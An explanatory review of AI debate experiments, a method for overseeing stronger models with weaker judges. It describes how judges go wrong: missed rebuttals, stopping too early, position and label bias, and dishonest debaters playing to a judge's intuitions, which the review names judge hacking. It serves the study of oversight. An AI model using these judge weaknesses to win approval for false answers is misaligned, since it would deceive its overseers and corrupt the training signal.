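# How judges go wrong in AI debate experiments

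## How does a debate experiment show that the judge was wrong?

AI debate is a method for supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. Two debaters, either AI models or people standing in for them, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge who knows less than they do, also a person or a model, then picks an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for training AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to check directly. In that scheme, the verdict decides which debater earns the reward, so if the judge makes systematic errors, debaters will learn to exploit them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) discusses this failure under the name judge hacking. To find out how often judges err, researchers run debates on questions they can already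 answer.

### The debate game

In the original game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and one debater's win is the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has now changed sides twice, and would have chosen Alaska if the debate had ended one statement earlier.

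The judge hears only one of the many lines of argument that the debaters could have pursued. Irving and colleagues argue that this is enough if both debaters are strong, because each will have picked the line most likely to win. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater's best way to win is to tell the truth. They support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a fast algorithm replaces the human judge. If the debaters play perfectly, this algorithm can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes problems thought to be far harder than any it could solve alone. The algorithm in the proof never misapplies its test, but the paper leaves open whether people are good enough judges. Irving and colleagues worry that a person may already believe the false statement or be unable to follow the argument.

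In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree, so nobody has to lie. In most experiments, researchers instead give the correct answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other. The first is called the honest debater and the second the dishonest debater, whatever either believes. Irving and colleagues recommended assigning answers this way for testing, partly because human debaters might otherwise tell the truth out of habit. If the honest debater can beat any dishonest opponent, honesty is the winning strategy.

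Speaking order also varies. In sequential debate, the second speaker sees what the first has just said and can answer it in the same round. In simultaneous debate, each debater sees only the earlier rounds. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used both. Opening statements were simultaneous, so that neither debater could frame the question by speaking first and the dishonest debater had to invent a story without seeing the honest debater's opening. Later speeches were sequential, which made the debate easier for the judge to follow.

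### Why the experimenters must know the answer

Debate is meant for questions that nobody can check independently, but on such questions nobody can tell whether the judge was right. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) therefore proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. They added that the false answer has to be plausible, or the honest debater wins for uninteresting reasons, and that the debaters must know more than the judge, who must still be able to check some facts. They also said that the complete argument for the right answer should be too long to fit into the debate, and that there should be no "tells", such as a liar's hesitation, that would let the judge identify the dishonest debater without weighing the arguments.

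In the 2018 paper's small experiment, every image of a handwritten digit came with its true label, so Irving and colleagues could tell when the judge was wrong. Two programs argued over which digit an image contained, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels that the debaters had revealed in turn. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the pixels were chosen by debaters who had committed to their claims in advance. Irving and colleagues could also see which lies had succeeded, and most were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. They suspected this was because debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so an honest debater could not show the judge a dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

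### What debate is compared with

A count of wrong verdicts means little without a baseline, and most experiments use two. One is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed. The judge can question the adviser, but knows that the assigned answer is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human approval, where a model learns to sound right to someone who cannot check. The adviser has the same information as the debaters, so comparing the judge's errors in consultancy and debate shows the effect of adding an opponent.

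Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is an easy procedure to beat because the adviser has to defend so many wrong answers. When they looked only at cases where the adviser was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself, that answer was correct on 88% of questions with a source text and 84% of text questions without one. Assigning the adviser right and wrong answers equally often therefore makes it much less reliable than the same model would be if it chose its own answers.

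The other comparison is the direct-answer baseline, which is the judge's accuracy when given only the question and its possible answers, with no debater or adviser. It shows whether debate helped at all. It also reveals whether judges can guess the answers, or whether a model judge can answer from its training data. With two options, random guessing gives 50%. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), model judges scored 48% on this baseline and human judges scored 60%, so the human judges could get some information from the wording alone.

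A separate baseline gives only averages. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, some judges may still have moved from the right answer to the wrong one, as long as more moved the other way. Carro and colleagues avoid this problem by asking each judge for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate. They can then count how many judges the debate corrected and how many it misled.

### The QuALITY experiments

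Much of the evidence comes from one design, which uses QuALITY, Pang and colleagues' 2022 set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Debate researchers take its science-fiction stories, which are roughly 7,000 tokens (word fragments) long, and keep only the hard questions, which most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story but readers with unlimited time got right. They cut the four answer options to the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters can read the story. They may quote from it, and software marks each passage that matches the text word for word as a verified quotation, but anything else they write about the story may be false.

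Judges can't rely on outside knowledge to answer questions about fiction. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Khan and colleagues used the same materials, but their experiment differed in almost every other way.

| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | People, mostly from a university debate team; GPT-4 in separate sessions | Language models |
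| Judges | People from the same group of 19 participants | 21 trained people; four language models |
| Length | The judge decides after each round whether to go on | Three rounds |
| Speaking order | Simultaneous openings, then sequential | Simultaneous |
| Limit per speech | 750 characters, up to 250 of them quotation | 150 words |
| Questions from the judge | In every round | Only in an "interactive" version |
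| Feedback | Correct answer after each session | None after initial training |

Letting judges decide when to stop a debate allows an error that a fixed length prevents. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the formula log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with even odds scores −1, and one who stops at once with 99% on the wrong answer scores about −6.6. Another round lowers the score by only 0.05, so a judge who is 90% sure can expect to benefit from continuing if the round raises that confidence by two points. A judge who stops before an opponent has had the chance to reply has therefore made an avoidable mistake. Khan and colleagues' judges could not make this mistake, but in the basic version they read a finished transcript and could not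 ask about whatever puzzled them.

### Hidden information and greater ability

In the QuALITY design, the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. This information gap stands in for the situation that motivates debate, where the debaters are more capable than the judge. Irving and colleagues described the substitution in 2018 as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", because the AI systems of the time were weaker than people at most tasks. In a capability gap, everyone sees the same material, and the debaters are models more capable than the judge.

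Khan and colleagues also tested a capability gap by having GPT-4 debate general-knowledge exam questions before a weaker judge, Claude 2. The judge did no better with the debate than without it. The researchers suspected it was too weak to weigh the arguments, and noted that a judge with its own knowledge can ignore the transcript. An information gap forces the judge to rely on the debaters.

Later experiments returned to the harder case. Kenton and colleagues included mathematics, logic and science questions with no hidden text. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, before less capable models and 507 human participants. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the weaker judge sees a problem and a stronger model's proposed answer, then decides whether the answer deserves a reward.

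The likely causes of a wrong verdict depend on whether the debaters have more information than the judge or more ability. With an information gap, the judge may have reasoned well from the passages shown but lacked the one that mattered. With a capability gap, nothing is hidden from the judge, who more likely failed to follow the reasoning or would not give up a prior belief. Experiments on QuALITY use an information gap, so their results are weak evidence about how judges cope with arguments that are too difficult for them.

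### Three causes of a wrong verdict

Experimenters summarise verdicts by judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that pick the correct answer, and calibration, how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. A well-calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence is right about eight times in ten. Neither measure explains individual errors, so both QuALITY teams reviewed the sessions that human judges had decided wrongly and tagged each with one or more causes. Most of their categories describe a mistake by the judge, a poor case from the honest debater, or a flawed question.

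An invented debate shows how the same verdict could have any of these causes. In the story, an engineer named Orla switches off her colony's radio beacon, and the judge must decide why. According to the answer key, she wants to hide the colony from an approaching ship. The wrong option is that she wants to save power for the hospital. The dishonest debater quotes a line in which the hospital lights flicker and Orla glances at the power gauge. The judge chooses the hospital answer, and the experimenters record an error.

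Suppose the honest debater had answered with a verified quotation in which Orla mentions that the hospital has its own generator. The judge saw this rebuttal and still chose the hospital, so the mistake is the judge's. Now suppose the generator line is in the story, but the honest debater never quoted it and only repeated that Orla was afraid of the ship. The transcript then supported the hospital answer better, and a careful judge would have chosen it too, so the fault lies in the honest debater's poor case. Finally, suppose the story has no generator and Orla gives her captain both reasons in one sentence. Both debaters quoted fairly, and the verdict counts as wrong only because the question writer had one of two good reasons in mind.

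Judge accuracy drops by the same amount whether the judge made a mistake, the case for the correct answer was poor, or the question was flawed. To tell the first two apart, someone has to read the transcript and check whether it contained enough to reach the correct answer. They also have to read the story to recognise a flawed question.

Michael and colleagues estimated how much flawed questions alone might lower judges' accuracy. After each session, the debaters, who had read the story, rated whether the official answer was correct. They called it a toss-up in 10% of cases and leaned against it in another 3%, so the researchers put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%. The true limit may be higher, since a debater can often guess which answer the question writer intended even while disagreeing with it. Khan and colleagues filtered questions more strictly, keeping only those that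 every unhurried reader had rated answerable and unambiguous.

Correct verdicts need the same scrutiny. Khan and colleagues found that models trained to be honest often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. If the dishonest debater always concedes, judge accuracy is 100%, but the experiment hasn't tested the judge. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, dishonest debaters tended to take longer over their speeches, which could have given them away, so the software held back each pair of speeches until both were ready.

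In practice, the causes of a wrong verdict overlap. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate on theoretical computer science in which the judge, a layperson with little chance to speak, picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question. The honest debater could easily have cleared this up, but did not know what the judge was thinking. In their next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout.

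## What went wrong in the debates that judges decided wrongly?

Three teams have read transcripts of wrongly decided debates to find out why the judges erred. Michael et al. and Khan et al. read every QuALITY debate that their human judges got wrong. Kenton et al. read 24 debates that a model judge got wrong, 12 on logic problems and 12 on questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. In the QuALITY debates, the most common fault was that the honest debater left out good evidence. On the logic problems, the judge was at fault in nearly every case.

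### How often each fault occurred

Both QuALITY teams reported each tag as a percentage of the wrong verdicts. These percentages are hard to compare between experiments, because a fault makes up a larger share of the errors when other errors become rarer. Dividing each tag's count by the total number of debates, including those that judges got right, avoids this problem.

Michael and colleagues ran 154 debates between people, and judges were right in 84% of them. The percentages they report are consistent with 24 wrong verdicts. They tagged 38% of these with an inattentive judge, which is nine debates, or 6% of the total. Khan and colleagues counted 161 wrong verdicts out of 953, but most of those came from consultancy. In their debates, which used model debaters, judges were wrong 12% of the time, which is consistent with about 57 wrong verdicts in roughly 475 debates. The counts below are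 calculated from the reported percentages, and a debate with several faults appears in several rows.

| Fault | Human debaters: share of 24 wrong verdicts | Share of all 154 debates | Model debaters: share of about 57 wrong verdicts | Share of all 475 or so debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used evidence poorly | 46% (11) | 7% | 67% (38) | 8% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 21% (5) | 3% | 26% (15) | 3% |
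| Judge was inattentive | 38% (9) | 6% | 25% (14) | 3% |
| Intuition misled the judge | 29% (7) | 5% | 5% (3) | 0.6% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% (6) | 4% | Not possible | |
| Judge misread the question | 17% (4) | 3% | No such tag | |
| Superficial behaviour swayed the judge | 13% (3) | 2% | No such tag | |
| Judge stopped straight after changing sides | 8% (2) | 1% | Not possible | |
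| Rhetoric or style swayed the judge | 8% (2) | 1% | No such tag | |
| Question was faulty | 13% (3) | 2% | No such tag | |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotations | No such tag | | 26% (15) | 3% |
| Correct answer was only implicit in the story | 4% (1) | 0.6% | 14% (8) | 2% |
| Debate was confusing | 4% (1) | 0.6% | 9% (5) | 1% |

Poor use of evidence was the most common tag in both experiments. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater often failed to quote a line in the story that proved the correct answer or disproved a claim by the dishonest debater. Some debaters instead repeated a quotation from an earlier round.

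Wrong verdicts involving faults by the debaters made up 8% of all debates between models and 7% of those between people. In both experiments, honest debaters lost after failing to answer their opponents in about 3% of debates. The debaters' faults account for a larger share of the wrong verdicts in the second experiment, 67% against 46%, mainly because its judges made fewer mistakes of their own.

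The published percentages give only limits on how often judges made mistakes, but even the limits that make the gap smallest show fewer mistakes in Khan and colleagues' experiment than in the earlier one by Michael and colleagues. Khan and colleagues gave out about 20 tags for judges' mistakes. Even if each was for a different debate, at least 37 of the 57 wrong verdicts involved no mistake by the judge that the readers could identify, and judges' mistakes contributed to at most 4% of all debates. Michael and colleagues tagged at least nine debates with a judge's mistake, or 6% of the total, and possibly all 24.

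The shares also limit how much removing any single fault could improve accuracy. If every judge in the first experiment had noticed every clear argument, accuracy would have risen by at most six points, from 84% to 90%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the 24 debates had about 58 tags in total, and a judge who noticed every clear argument could still have decided wrongly for another reason.

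### Rebuttals that judges missed

Michael and colleagues called a judge inattentive when the honest debater made a clear argument that the judge missed. They published five randomly chosen debates between people. In the only one with a wrong verdict, the judge asked for evidence, heard that there was none, and voted for the unsupported answer anyway.

The question is about the title of the story "Jupiter's Joke", in which a court sends Casey Ritter to Jupiter to trade emeralds for the secret of antigravity. According to the answer key, the joke is that the scorpion-like creatures there are less dangerous than their reputation suggests. The wrong answer is that they are tricking Casey and plan to steal the emeralds and hold him for ransom.

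The honest debater began by wrongly claiming that the emeralds were already on Jupiter. The dishonest debater produced a verified quotation that placed them on Mars, and the honest debater admitted to having read too quickly. When the judge asked for evidence of the theft and the ransom, the dishonest debater replied that the story broke off too early to give any direct evidence. The honest debater pointed out that nothing in the story suggested a ransom, and that the first scorpion Casey meets sincerely wants the trade to go ahead.

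The judge nevertheless put 90% on the wrong answer. The judge said the honest debater had now been "caught in a flat-out lie" twice, and thought that was enough to settle the matter. But the location of the emeralds hardly affected the question, while the lack of any evidence for a ransom undermined half of the wrong answer. The judge was not solely to blame. The honest debater had made a careless mistake and took two rounds to deal with it, and the question was so vague that neither side could point to a joke in the text.

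In two of the 24 wrongly decided debates, the honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it. Judges usually punished obvious lies, although they had been asked only to estimate which answer the question writer had marked as correct. Punishing lies works well if honest debaters never say anything false. In the original proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, a judge should automatically vote against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest debaters can misread a story and judges cannot always tell whether a debater has lied.

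One of these falsehoods was deliberate. In a debate on the story "Stalemate in Space", the honest debater claimed that a second woman had fired a fatal shot, and the opponent used quotations to argue that only the heroine could have fired it. The judge then assigned a 99% probability to the wrong answer. That answer could only be right if a telepath had also read the heroine's true thoughts, and the judge had remarked a round earlier that the dishonest debater had no evidence of this. The dishonest debater never supplied any, but won the debate by winning the dispute about the shooting.

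### Failures on logic problems

Human judges on QuALITY can miss a rebuttal because they are piecing together an unfamiliar story from fragments. Kenton and colleagues found the same failure on PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems in which the question contains every fact needed for the answer. In an invented example, the question states that all cats are carnivores, that no carnivore is herbivorous, and that Fae is a cat. The correct option is a chain of reasoning from these facts to the conclusion that Fae is not herbivorous. The researchers made the wrong option by reversing the statements in the correct chain, so it might include the step "cats are not carnivores".

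The judge in these failures was Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, so the debaters had no advantage over it in information or capability. The judge could have found the flaw by checking each step against the facts. The readers attributed 11 of the 12 failures to the judge's own logical errors and the other to poor debating by the honest debater. They also noted that the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly, but the judge did not use the rebuttal.

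It is unclear whether the judge overlooked the rebuttal or considered it but reasoned badly about which debater was right. Kenton and colleagues had judges write out their reasoning before answering, across a range of tasks. This made no consistent difference to accuracy and sometimes lowered it. They suspect that a weak judge who reasons independently pays less attention to better reasoning from the debaters.

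The same judge failed in quite different ways on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common falsehoods. In six of the 12 failures, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited the wrong answer. Two came from obviously poor debating by the honest debater, and one involved a question that nobody could have settled without checking an outside source. The other three were the judge's mistakes. One was a logical error, and in two the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question.

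The judge and the debaters were the same on both sets, so the difference must come largely from the questions. A formal logic problem is hard to read in more than one way, and its wrong option contains a definite error, so a wrong verdict is usually the judge's mistake. Everyday questions are easier for a dishonest debater to exploit. The researchers read 12 failed debates from each set, so these counts describe how the debates failed on each task but can't be used to estimate how often they failed.

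### Stopping too soon

In six of the 24 wrongly decided debates that Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater had replied to the other. In two more, the judge stopped immediately after changing sides. These eight are a third of the wrongly decided debates and 5% of all the debates.

A judge who ends a debate right after changing their mind risks deciding wrongly, even late in the debate. After each round, the judge writes comments and a probability for each answer, which both debaters can read. The debater whose answer now seems less likely can challenge the judge's reasons only if the debate continues.

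Michael and colleagues give an example of a debate that the judge ended early. In the story "The Avenger", a coldly logical superhuman named Robert kills Peter, the scientist who helped create him. The judge had to decide what readers understand about the opening scene by the end of the story. The correct answer is that Robert is logical but torn about the killing, and the wrong one is that he is governed completely by cold logic. The honest debater quoted a line from the opening in which a tear runs down Robert's cheek, while the dishonest debater quoted a later speech in which Robert calls himself "a being of logic".

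The judge complained that the honest debater relied on early material, although the question was about the opening scene. The judge then put 70% on the wrong answer and ended the debate, expecting "no follow up". This left the honest debater no chance to explain why the early material mattered, or to ask how a man ruled entirely by logic could be crying. Under the experiment's scoring rule, the judge could have expected to gain from another round even if it raised their confidence only from 70% to 75%.

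Another judge also put 70% on the wrong answer after the opening statements, but continued the debate and reached the correct answer. In "The Cool War", a Russian spy named Pashkov sells arms to two Cuban agents, and the debaters disagreed about whether he wanted them as scapegoats (the correct answer) or wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. The judge initially thought the honest debater's evidence did not mention arms, although the quotation mentioned "a cache of small arms". When the honest debater objected in the next round, the judge admitted the mistake and moved to 60% for the correct answer, then to 99% after the third round.

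If that judge had stopped after one round, they would have reached the wrong verdict through inattention as well as haste. The extra round let a debater notice the judge's mistake and correct it. But the researchers chose both transcripts to illustrate how an extra round can help, so we can't tell from them how often it does.

Judges may have stopped when the scoring rule favoured going on because their score affected only their place on a leaderboard, not their hourly wage. Michael and colleagues suspect that the time and effort of judging another round, which their formula left out, also discouraged judges from continuing. Some judges were also overconfident. When judges of these debates reported at least 95% confidence, they were wrong 12% of the time.

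Debaters, too, can misjudge when to stop. In pilot debates without questions from the judge, the debate continued until both debaters agreed to end it, and they often ended it too early. The researchers attributed this to honest debaters overestimating the strength of their case, perhaps because people who know the answer find it hard to imagine not knowing it.

Khan and colleagues fixed debates at three rounds, partly so that judges could not stop them early. Three was the fewest rounds that let a debater criticise its opponent in the second and defend itself in the third. A fixed length can still cut a debate short. Debaters give their last speeches simultaneously, so neither can answer a new claim the other makes in them. In a survey during the preparatory experiments, answered by 16 of the 21 judges, 44% of respondents said that more than three rounds would be useful.

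### Why one group of judges made fewer mistakes

Fixing the number of rounds removed two of the mistakes in the earlier experiment. Inattention and misleading intuition were also less common in the later one, and one likely reason is the choice of judges. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and, after a training phase and a test, kept 21 based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts, without using the correct answers. The judges then practised on several more batches of questions before the final experiment.

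Michael and colleagues drew their judges from the same pool as their debaters, and their skill at judging varied widely. The best two judges made no mistakes in their combined 36 debates, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time, so the errors came disproportionately from the weaker half. A selection process might have excluded some of those weaker judges, although judges who agree with others are not necessarily good at judging.

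The pace of the debates may also have contributed to judges' mistakes. Participants in the earlier experiment could take their turns whenever they logged in, although the researchers set aside times each week for them to work together. The judge of "The Cool War" blamed a lapse "last week" for overlooking the quotation. A judge who returns to a debate after several days can easily forget what a quotation contained. In the later experiment, judges who read a finished transcript did not have to wait between turns.

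Misleading intuition shows the largest gap between the two experiments, at 5% of debates in one and less than 1% in the other. Part of the gap may come from different definitions. Michael and colleagues used the tag when the dishonest debater played to a judge's false intuition, while Khan and colleagues used it when the judge relied on a wrong hunch or earlier belief. Different procedures could also have produced a real gap. In the earlier experiment, debaters always saw the judge's comments and current probabilities, so a dishonest debater could learn which way the judge was leaning and build on it. When the judge only reads the finished transcript, the debater has to guess what the judge is inclined to believe.

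The debaters explain less of the judges' error than one might expect. Khan and colleagues concluded that their model debaters were the main obstacle to higher accuracy, and their tags support this for their own experiment. But if models were just worse debaters than trained people, the honest side should have lost many more debates through poor use of evidence. It lost only slightly more, probably because its opponents were weaker too. A poor case for the correct answer can still win if the case for the wrong answer is worse, and the readers would then never have examined it.

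The questions also differed between the two experiments. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that earlier readers said needed more than a sentence or two of context, so that a debater could not settle the question with a single quotation. They also blamed three wrong verdicts on faulty questions. The later experiment's stricter filtering should have removed most of the faulty ones, but it did not guarantee that a debater could prove the answer by quoting. In 15 of that experiment's wrong verdicts, the readers thought the correct answer was hard to prove that way.

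### How reliable the tags are

All these comparisons rest on small numbers. Judges were inattentive in nine of 154 debates, which is compatible with an underlying rate between about 3% and 11%. The tags that appear twice could easily have appeared once or five times if the experiment were repeated. The cases are also not fully independent. Khan and colleagues gave each of the 47 questions in the final experiment to several judges, so a single difficult question may account for several of the 57 wrong verdicts.

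The readers also knew the correct answer and had the whole story, so they could easily spot the line the honest debater should have quoted or the argument that should have convinced the judge. Neither may have been obvious to a debater with a strict word limit or a judge facing two plausible accounts. This hindsight would inflate the counts for poor evidence and inattentive judges, which are among the most common tags in both experiments.

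In the earlier experiment, the four researchers who analysed the errors had also been debaters or judges, so they may have been explaining some of their own defeats. Neither error analysis reports how often two readers agreed on a tag. The judges explained their decisions, so the readers had some evidence of their thinking. For example, Khan and colleagues could tell that about two wrong verdicts were accidents because the judge's explanation argued for one answer but the judge had selected the other.

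A more basic problem is that the readers tagged only wrong verdicts. To know whether stopping early makes a judge more likely to be wrong, we would also have to count the judges who stopped early and were right. Such cases may not be rare. In the random sample from Michael and colleagues, two of the four correct verdicts came with reasons that a reader might have tagged as mistakes if the verdict had been wrong.

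In one debate, the dishonest debater had stopped arguing and asked for the judge's vote as a favour. The judge correctly chose the other side, but said that the debate had taken too long and that the dishonest debater's emojis were annoying, "even if" that debater was the honest one. In the other, the debaters disagreed about whether a prisoner and his alien captor had both felt excitement or both felt alarm. After a single round, the judge correctly gave 99% to alarm, reasoning that nobody would be excited to be in a cell.

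## Does the order of speakers or answers change the verdict?

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer or speaker because of its place in the order. Researchers test for it by changing the order and checking whether the verdict changes. Unlike a missed rebuttal, this bias can't be spotted by reading the transcript, because the judge may not be aware of it and will usually give some other reason for the verdict.

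"Order" can refer to several things that experiments often change together. In the invented story about Orla's radio beacon, the question might list the hospital answer before or after the ship answer and label it A or B. The debater defending it might speak first or second in each round. A judge could be sensitive to any one of these alone, for example by favouring the answer labelled B wherever it appears.

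### The second-listed side, the letter B and the last word

*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) measured the three effects separately. The judges were late-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They read written debates from debate.org, a website where one user argued for a motion (Pro), another argued against it (Con), and the audience voted. Because the votes only record who convinced the audience, the experiment can show what influenced the judges but not how often they chose the side that was wrong.

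The researchers selected 1,300 debates, split equally among the four combinations of which side won (Pro or Con) and which side spoke last. A judge that always agreed with the audience would therefore favour neither Pro nor Con, nor the side that spoke last.

One experiment kept the debate the same and changed only the order in which the final question named the two sides. Switching from a random order to always naming Pro first moved 86 of GPT-3.5's verdicts from Pro to Con and 25 from Con to Pro. For GPT-4, the numbers were 54 and 6. Both models favoured the side named second. A random order already names Pro first about half the time, so switching from always naming Con first to always naming Pro first would probably have moved more verdicts.

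To test the effect of labels, the researchers randomised the sides' positions and swapped their names. Calling Pro "B" instead of "A" moved 178 of GPT-3.5's verdicts towards Pro and 59 away. The labels 1 and −1 had a much larger effect. Calling Pro "−1" instead of "1" moved 556 verdicts towards Pro and 33 away, so almost half of all verdicts changed. GPT-4 was also biased towards −1 (166 verdicts against 11) and B (36 against 4). GPT-3.5 had hardly any bias between M and N, which are also adjacent letters but are seldom used to rank things. The researchers concluded that the bias comes from how people normally use the labels.

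The third test was whether speaking last affected the verdict. Each side made one speech per round, so the side that spoke second also closed the debate. The counts below are for GPT-3.5, with Pro always named first in the final question.

| Labels (Pro / Con) | Pro closed: verdicts for Pro, Con | Con closed: verdicts for Pro, Con | Pro's share when closing and when not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A / B | 389, 253 | 215, 427 | 61%, 33% |
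| P / C | 408, 245 | 184, 460 | 62%, 29% |
| 1 / −1 | 238, 409 | 70, 575 | 37%, 11% |
| Pro / Con | 399, 218 | 248, 426 | 65%, 37% |

With every set of labels, Pro's share was at least 25 points higher when Pro spoke last. The audience's winners had spoken last no more often than its losers, so the preference for the last speaker can't simply reflect better debaters tending to go last. In the row for 1 and −1, speaking last still helped Pro, but the label 1 hurt it so much that it lost most debates in either order.

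GPT-4 favoured the closing side much less, choosing Pro only 6 to 10 percentage points more often when Pro closed. It showed the same kinds of preference on a second set of 52 much longer debates.

### What a swap test can show

Khan and colleagues showed their judges the same arguments twice, with answers A and B swapped the second time. They could do this because their debaters spoke simultaneously, so no debater replied to a speech from the same round. The test shows whether a verdict depended on something irrelevant, but because the swap changes an answer's place and letter together, it can't show which of them mattered.

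Among the model judges, GPT-3.5-Turbo was the most sensitive to a swap in order. Human judges showed little position bias when they read a debate, and more when they answered without one.

The researchers expected GPT-4-Turbo's confidence to be near 50% whenever the swap reversed its verdict. Its average confidence was lower in those cases, but in 25% of them it was still over 98% confident. One of two contradictory verdicts must be wrong, so the judge had been almost certain of a wrong answer. Averaging its probabilities from the two presentations would give each answer about 50%, which better reflects how reliable its verdicts were.

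Averaging accuracy over both orders is also common, and it keeps the score from depending on how the experimenter arranged the answers. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the correct answer is in place A and 60% of the time when it is in place B. If the experimenter puts the correct answer in place A for nine questions out of ten, the judge will score 78%. With nine out of ten in place B, the same judge will score 62%. Asking every question both ways gives 70%.

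Averaging over the two orders makes the measurement fair and stops a debater from gaining by having the better position, but it doesn't correct any verdicts, so the judge is still wrong 30% of the time. The average also doesn't show how the errors are spread across questions. Both judges below score 80% in one order and 60% in the other.

| Result when the judge sees a question both ways | First judge | Second judge |
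|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 60% | 40% |
| Right only with the correct answer in place A | 20% | 40% |
| Right only with the correct answer in place B | 0% | 20% |
| Wrong both times | 20% | 0% |

When the order is swapped, the first judge reverses its verdict on 20% of questions and the second on 60%. If an experimenter keeps only the verdicts that stay the same, the first judge is right on 75% of the remaining questions. The second is right on all of its remaining questions, but those are only 40% of the total. Both judges average 70% accuracy across the two orders, so reporting only the average makes them look equally good.

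A swap test can't detect an error that a judge makes in both orders. A judge that misses a rebuttal or prefers the longer speech can make the same mistake whichever side goes first. Liu, Liu and He found this kind of error in two models. GPT-3.5 still leaned towards Pro, and GPT-4 towards Con, after they randomised both the order of the sides and their labels.

Biases can also cancel out and make a judge look fairer than it is. In a small pilot, the same researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write an analysis before its verdict, as others had recommended to reduce position bias. Its preference for the second-named side seemed to shrink. But the researchers suspected that writing the analysis had introduced a bias towards Pro, which they had always named first, and that this was offsetting the original bias.

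### How often judges tested in 2026 reverse themselves

More recent models still change their verdicts when the order changes. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, gave 20 model judges opposing arguments about 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Some of these judges were the same model with different reasoning settings. The human judges had disagreed in every case, so there was no agreed right answer. Language models, including some of the model judges, wrote each side's argument separately, so either could come first.

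Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The rate was lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro and highest for GPT-5-nano, a small model, on its minimal reasoning setting. It was 14% to 17% for GPT-5.1 and 16% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

That model changed 58% of its verdicts but chose the party presented first 51% of the time. Its reversals went in both directions and cancelled out in the total, as some of the second judge's do in the example above. An experimenter who checked only whether the model favoured one position would have found nothing wrong.

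Seven of the 20 judges had a statistically significant preference, two for the first party and five for the second. Suttle and Lillis say an eighth, a Gemini model, also favoured the first party, but in their own figures it chose that party only 51% of the time. Because judges differ in which position they favour, an experimenter can't correct for position bias by assuming that every model shares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's preference for the second place.

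Some verdicts would have changed even if the order had stayed the same, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. To measure this, the researchers also had the judges decide the cases repeatedly from the facts alone. With the larger of two reasoning budgets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time. Two runs should therefore disagree, with one giving the usual answer and the other not, at most about 6% of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03). Reversing the order changed 18% of its verdicts, so the order probably mattered.

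The same calculation gives a different result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Given only the facts, it gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so up to 15% of pairs could disagree by chance, more than the 11% that disagreed when the order changed. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order had a substantial effect on almost all their judges, but chance could explain all of Gemini's reversals. The comparison is rough because a judge may be less consistent after reading two opposing arguments. Presenting the same arguments twice in the same order would be a better control.

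Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found similar reversal rates without any debate. Their judges picked the better of two finished answers. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 32% of verdicts by the smallest judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and 12% to 15% of verdicts by four releases of MiniMax. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones reversed themselves much less often (a correlation of −0.96), although this correlation comes from a single set of 419 questions.

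Software can also create what looks like position bias. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges discuss their verdicts, and the program recorded a vote for A whenever it could not read a judge's first verdict. The researchers did not track how often this happened, so the number of real votes for A is unknown.

### Does the first or the second speaker have the advantage?

A swap test works when the two sides have written their arguments separately. In a sequential debate, the replies wouldn't make sense if the speeches were printed in the opposite order. Researchers have to hold a new debate with the speaking order reversed, and the debaters will say different things. The second speaker might win more often because the judge is biased towards whoever spoke last, or because hearing the opponent first allowed a better reply, which would not be a bias in the judge.

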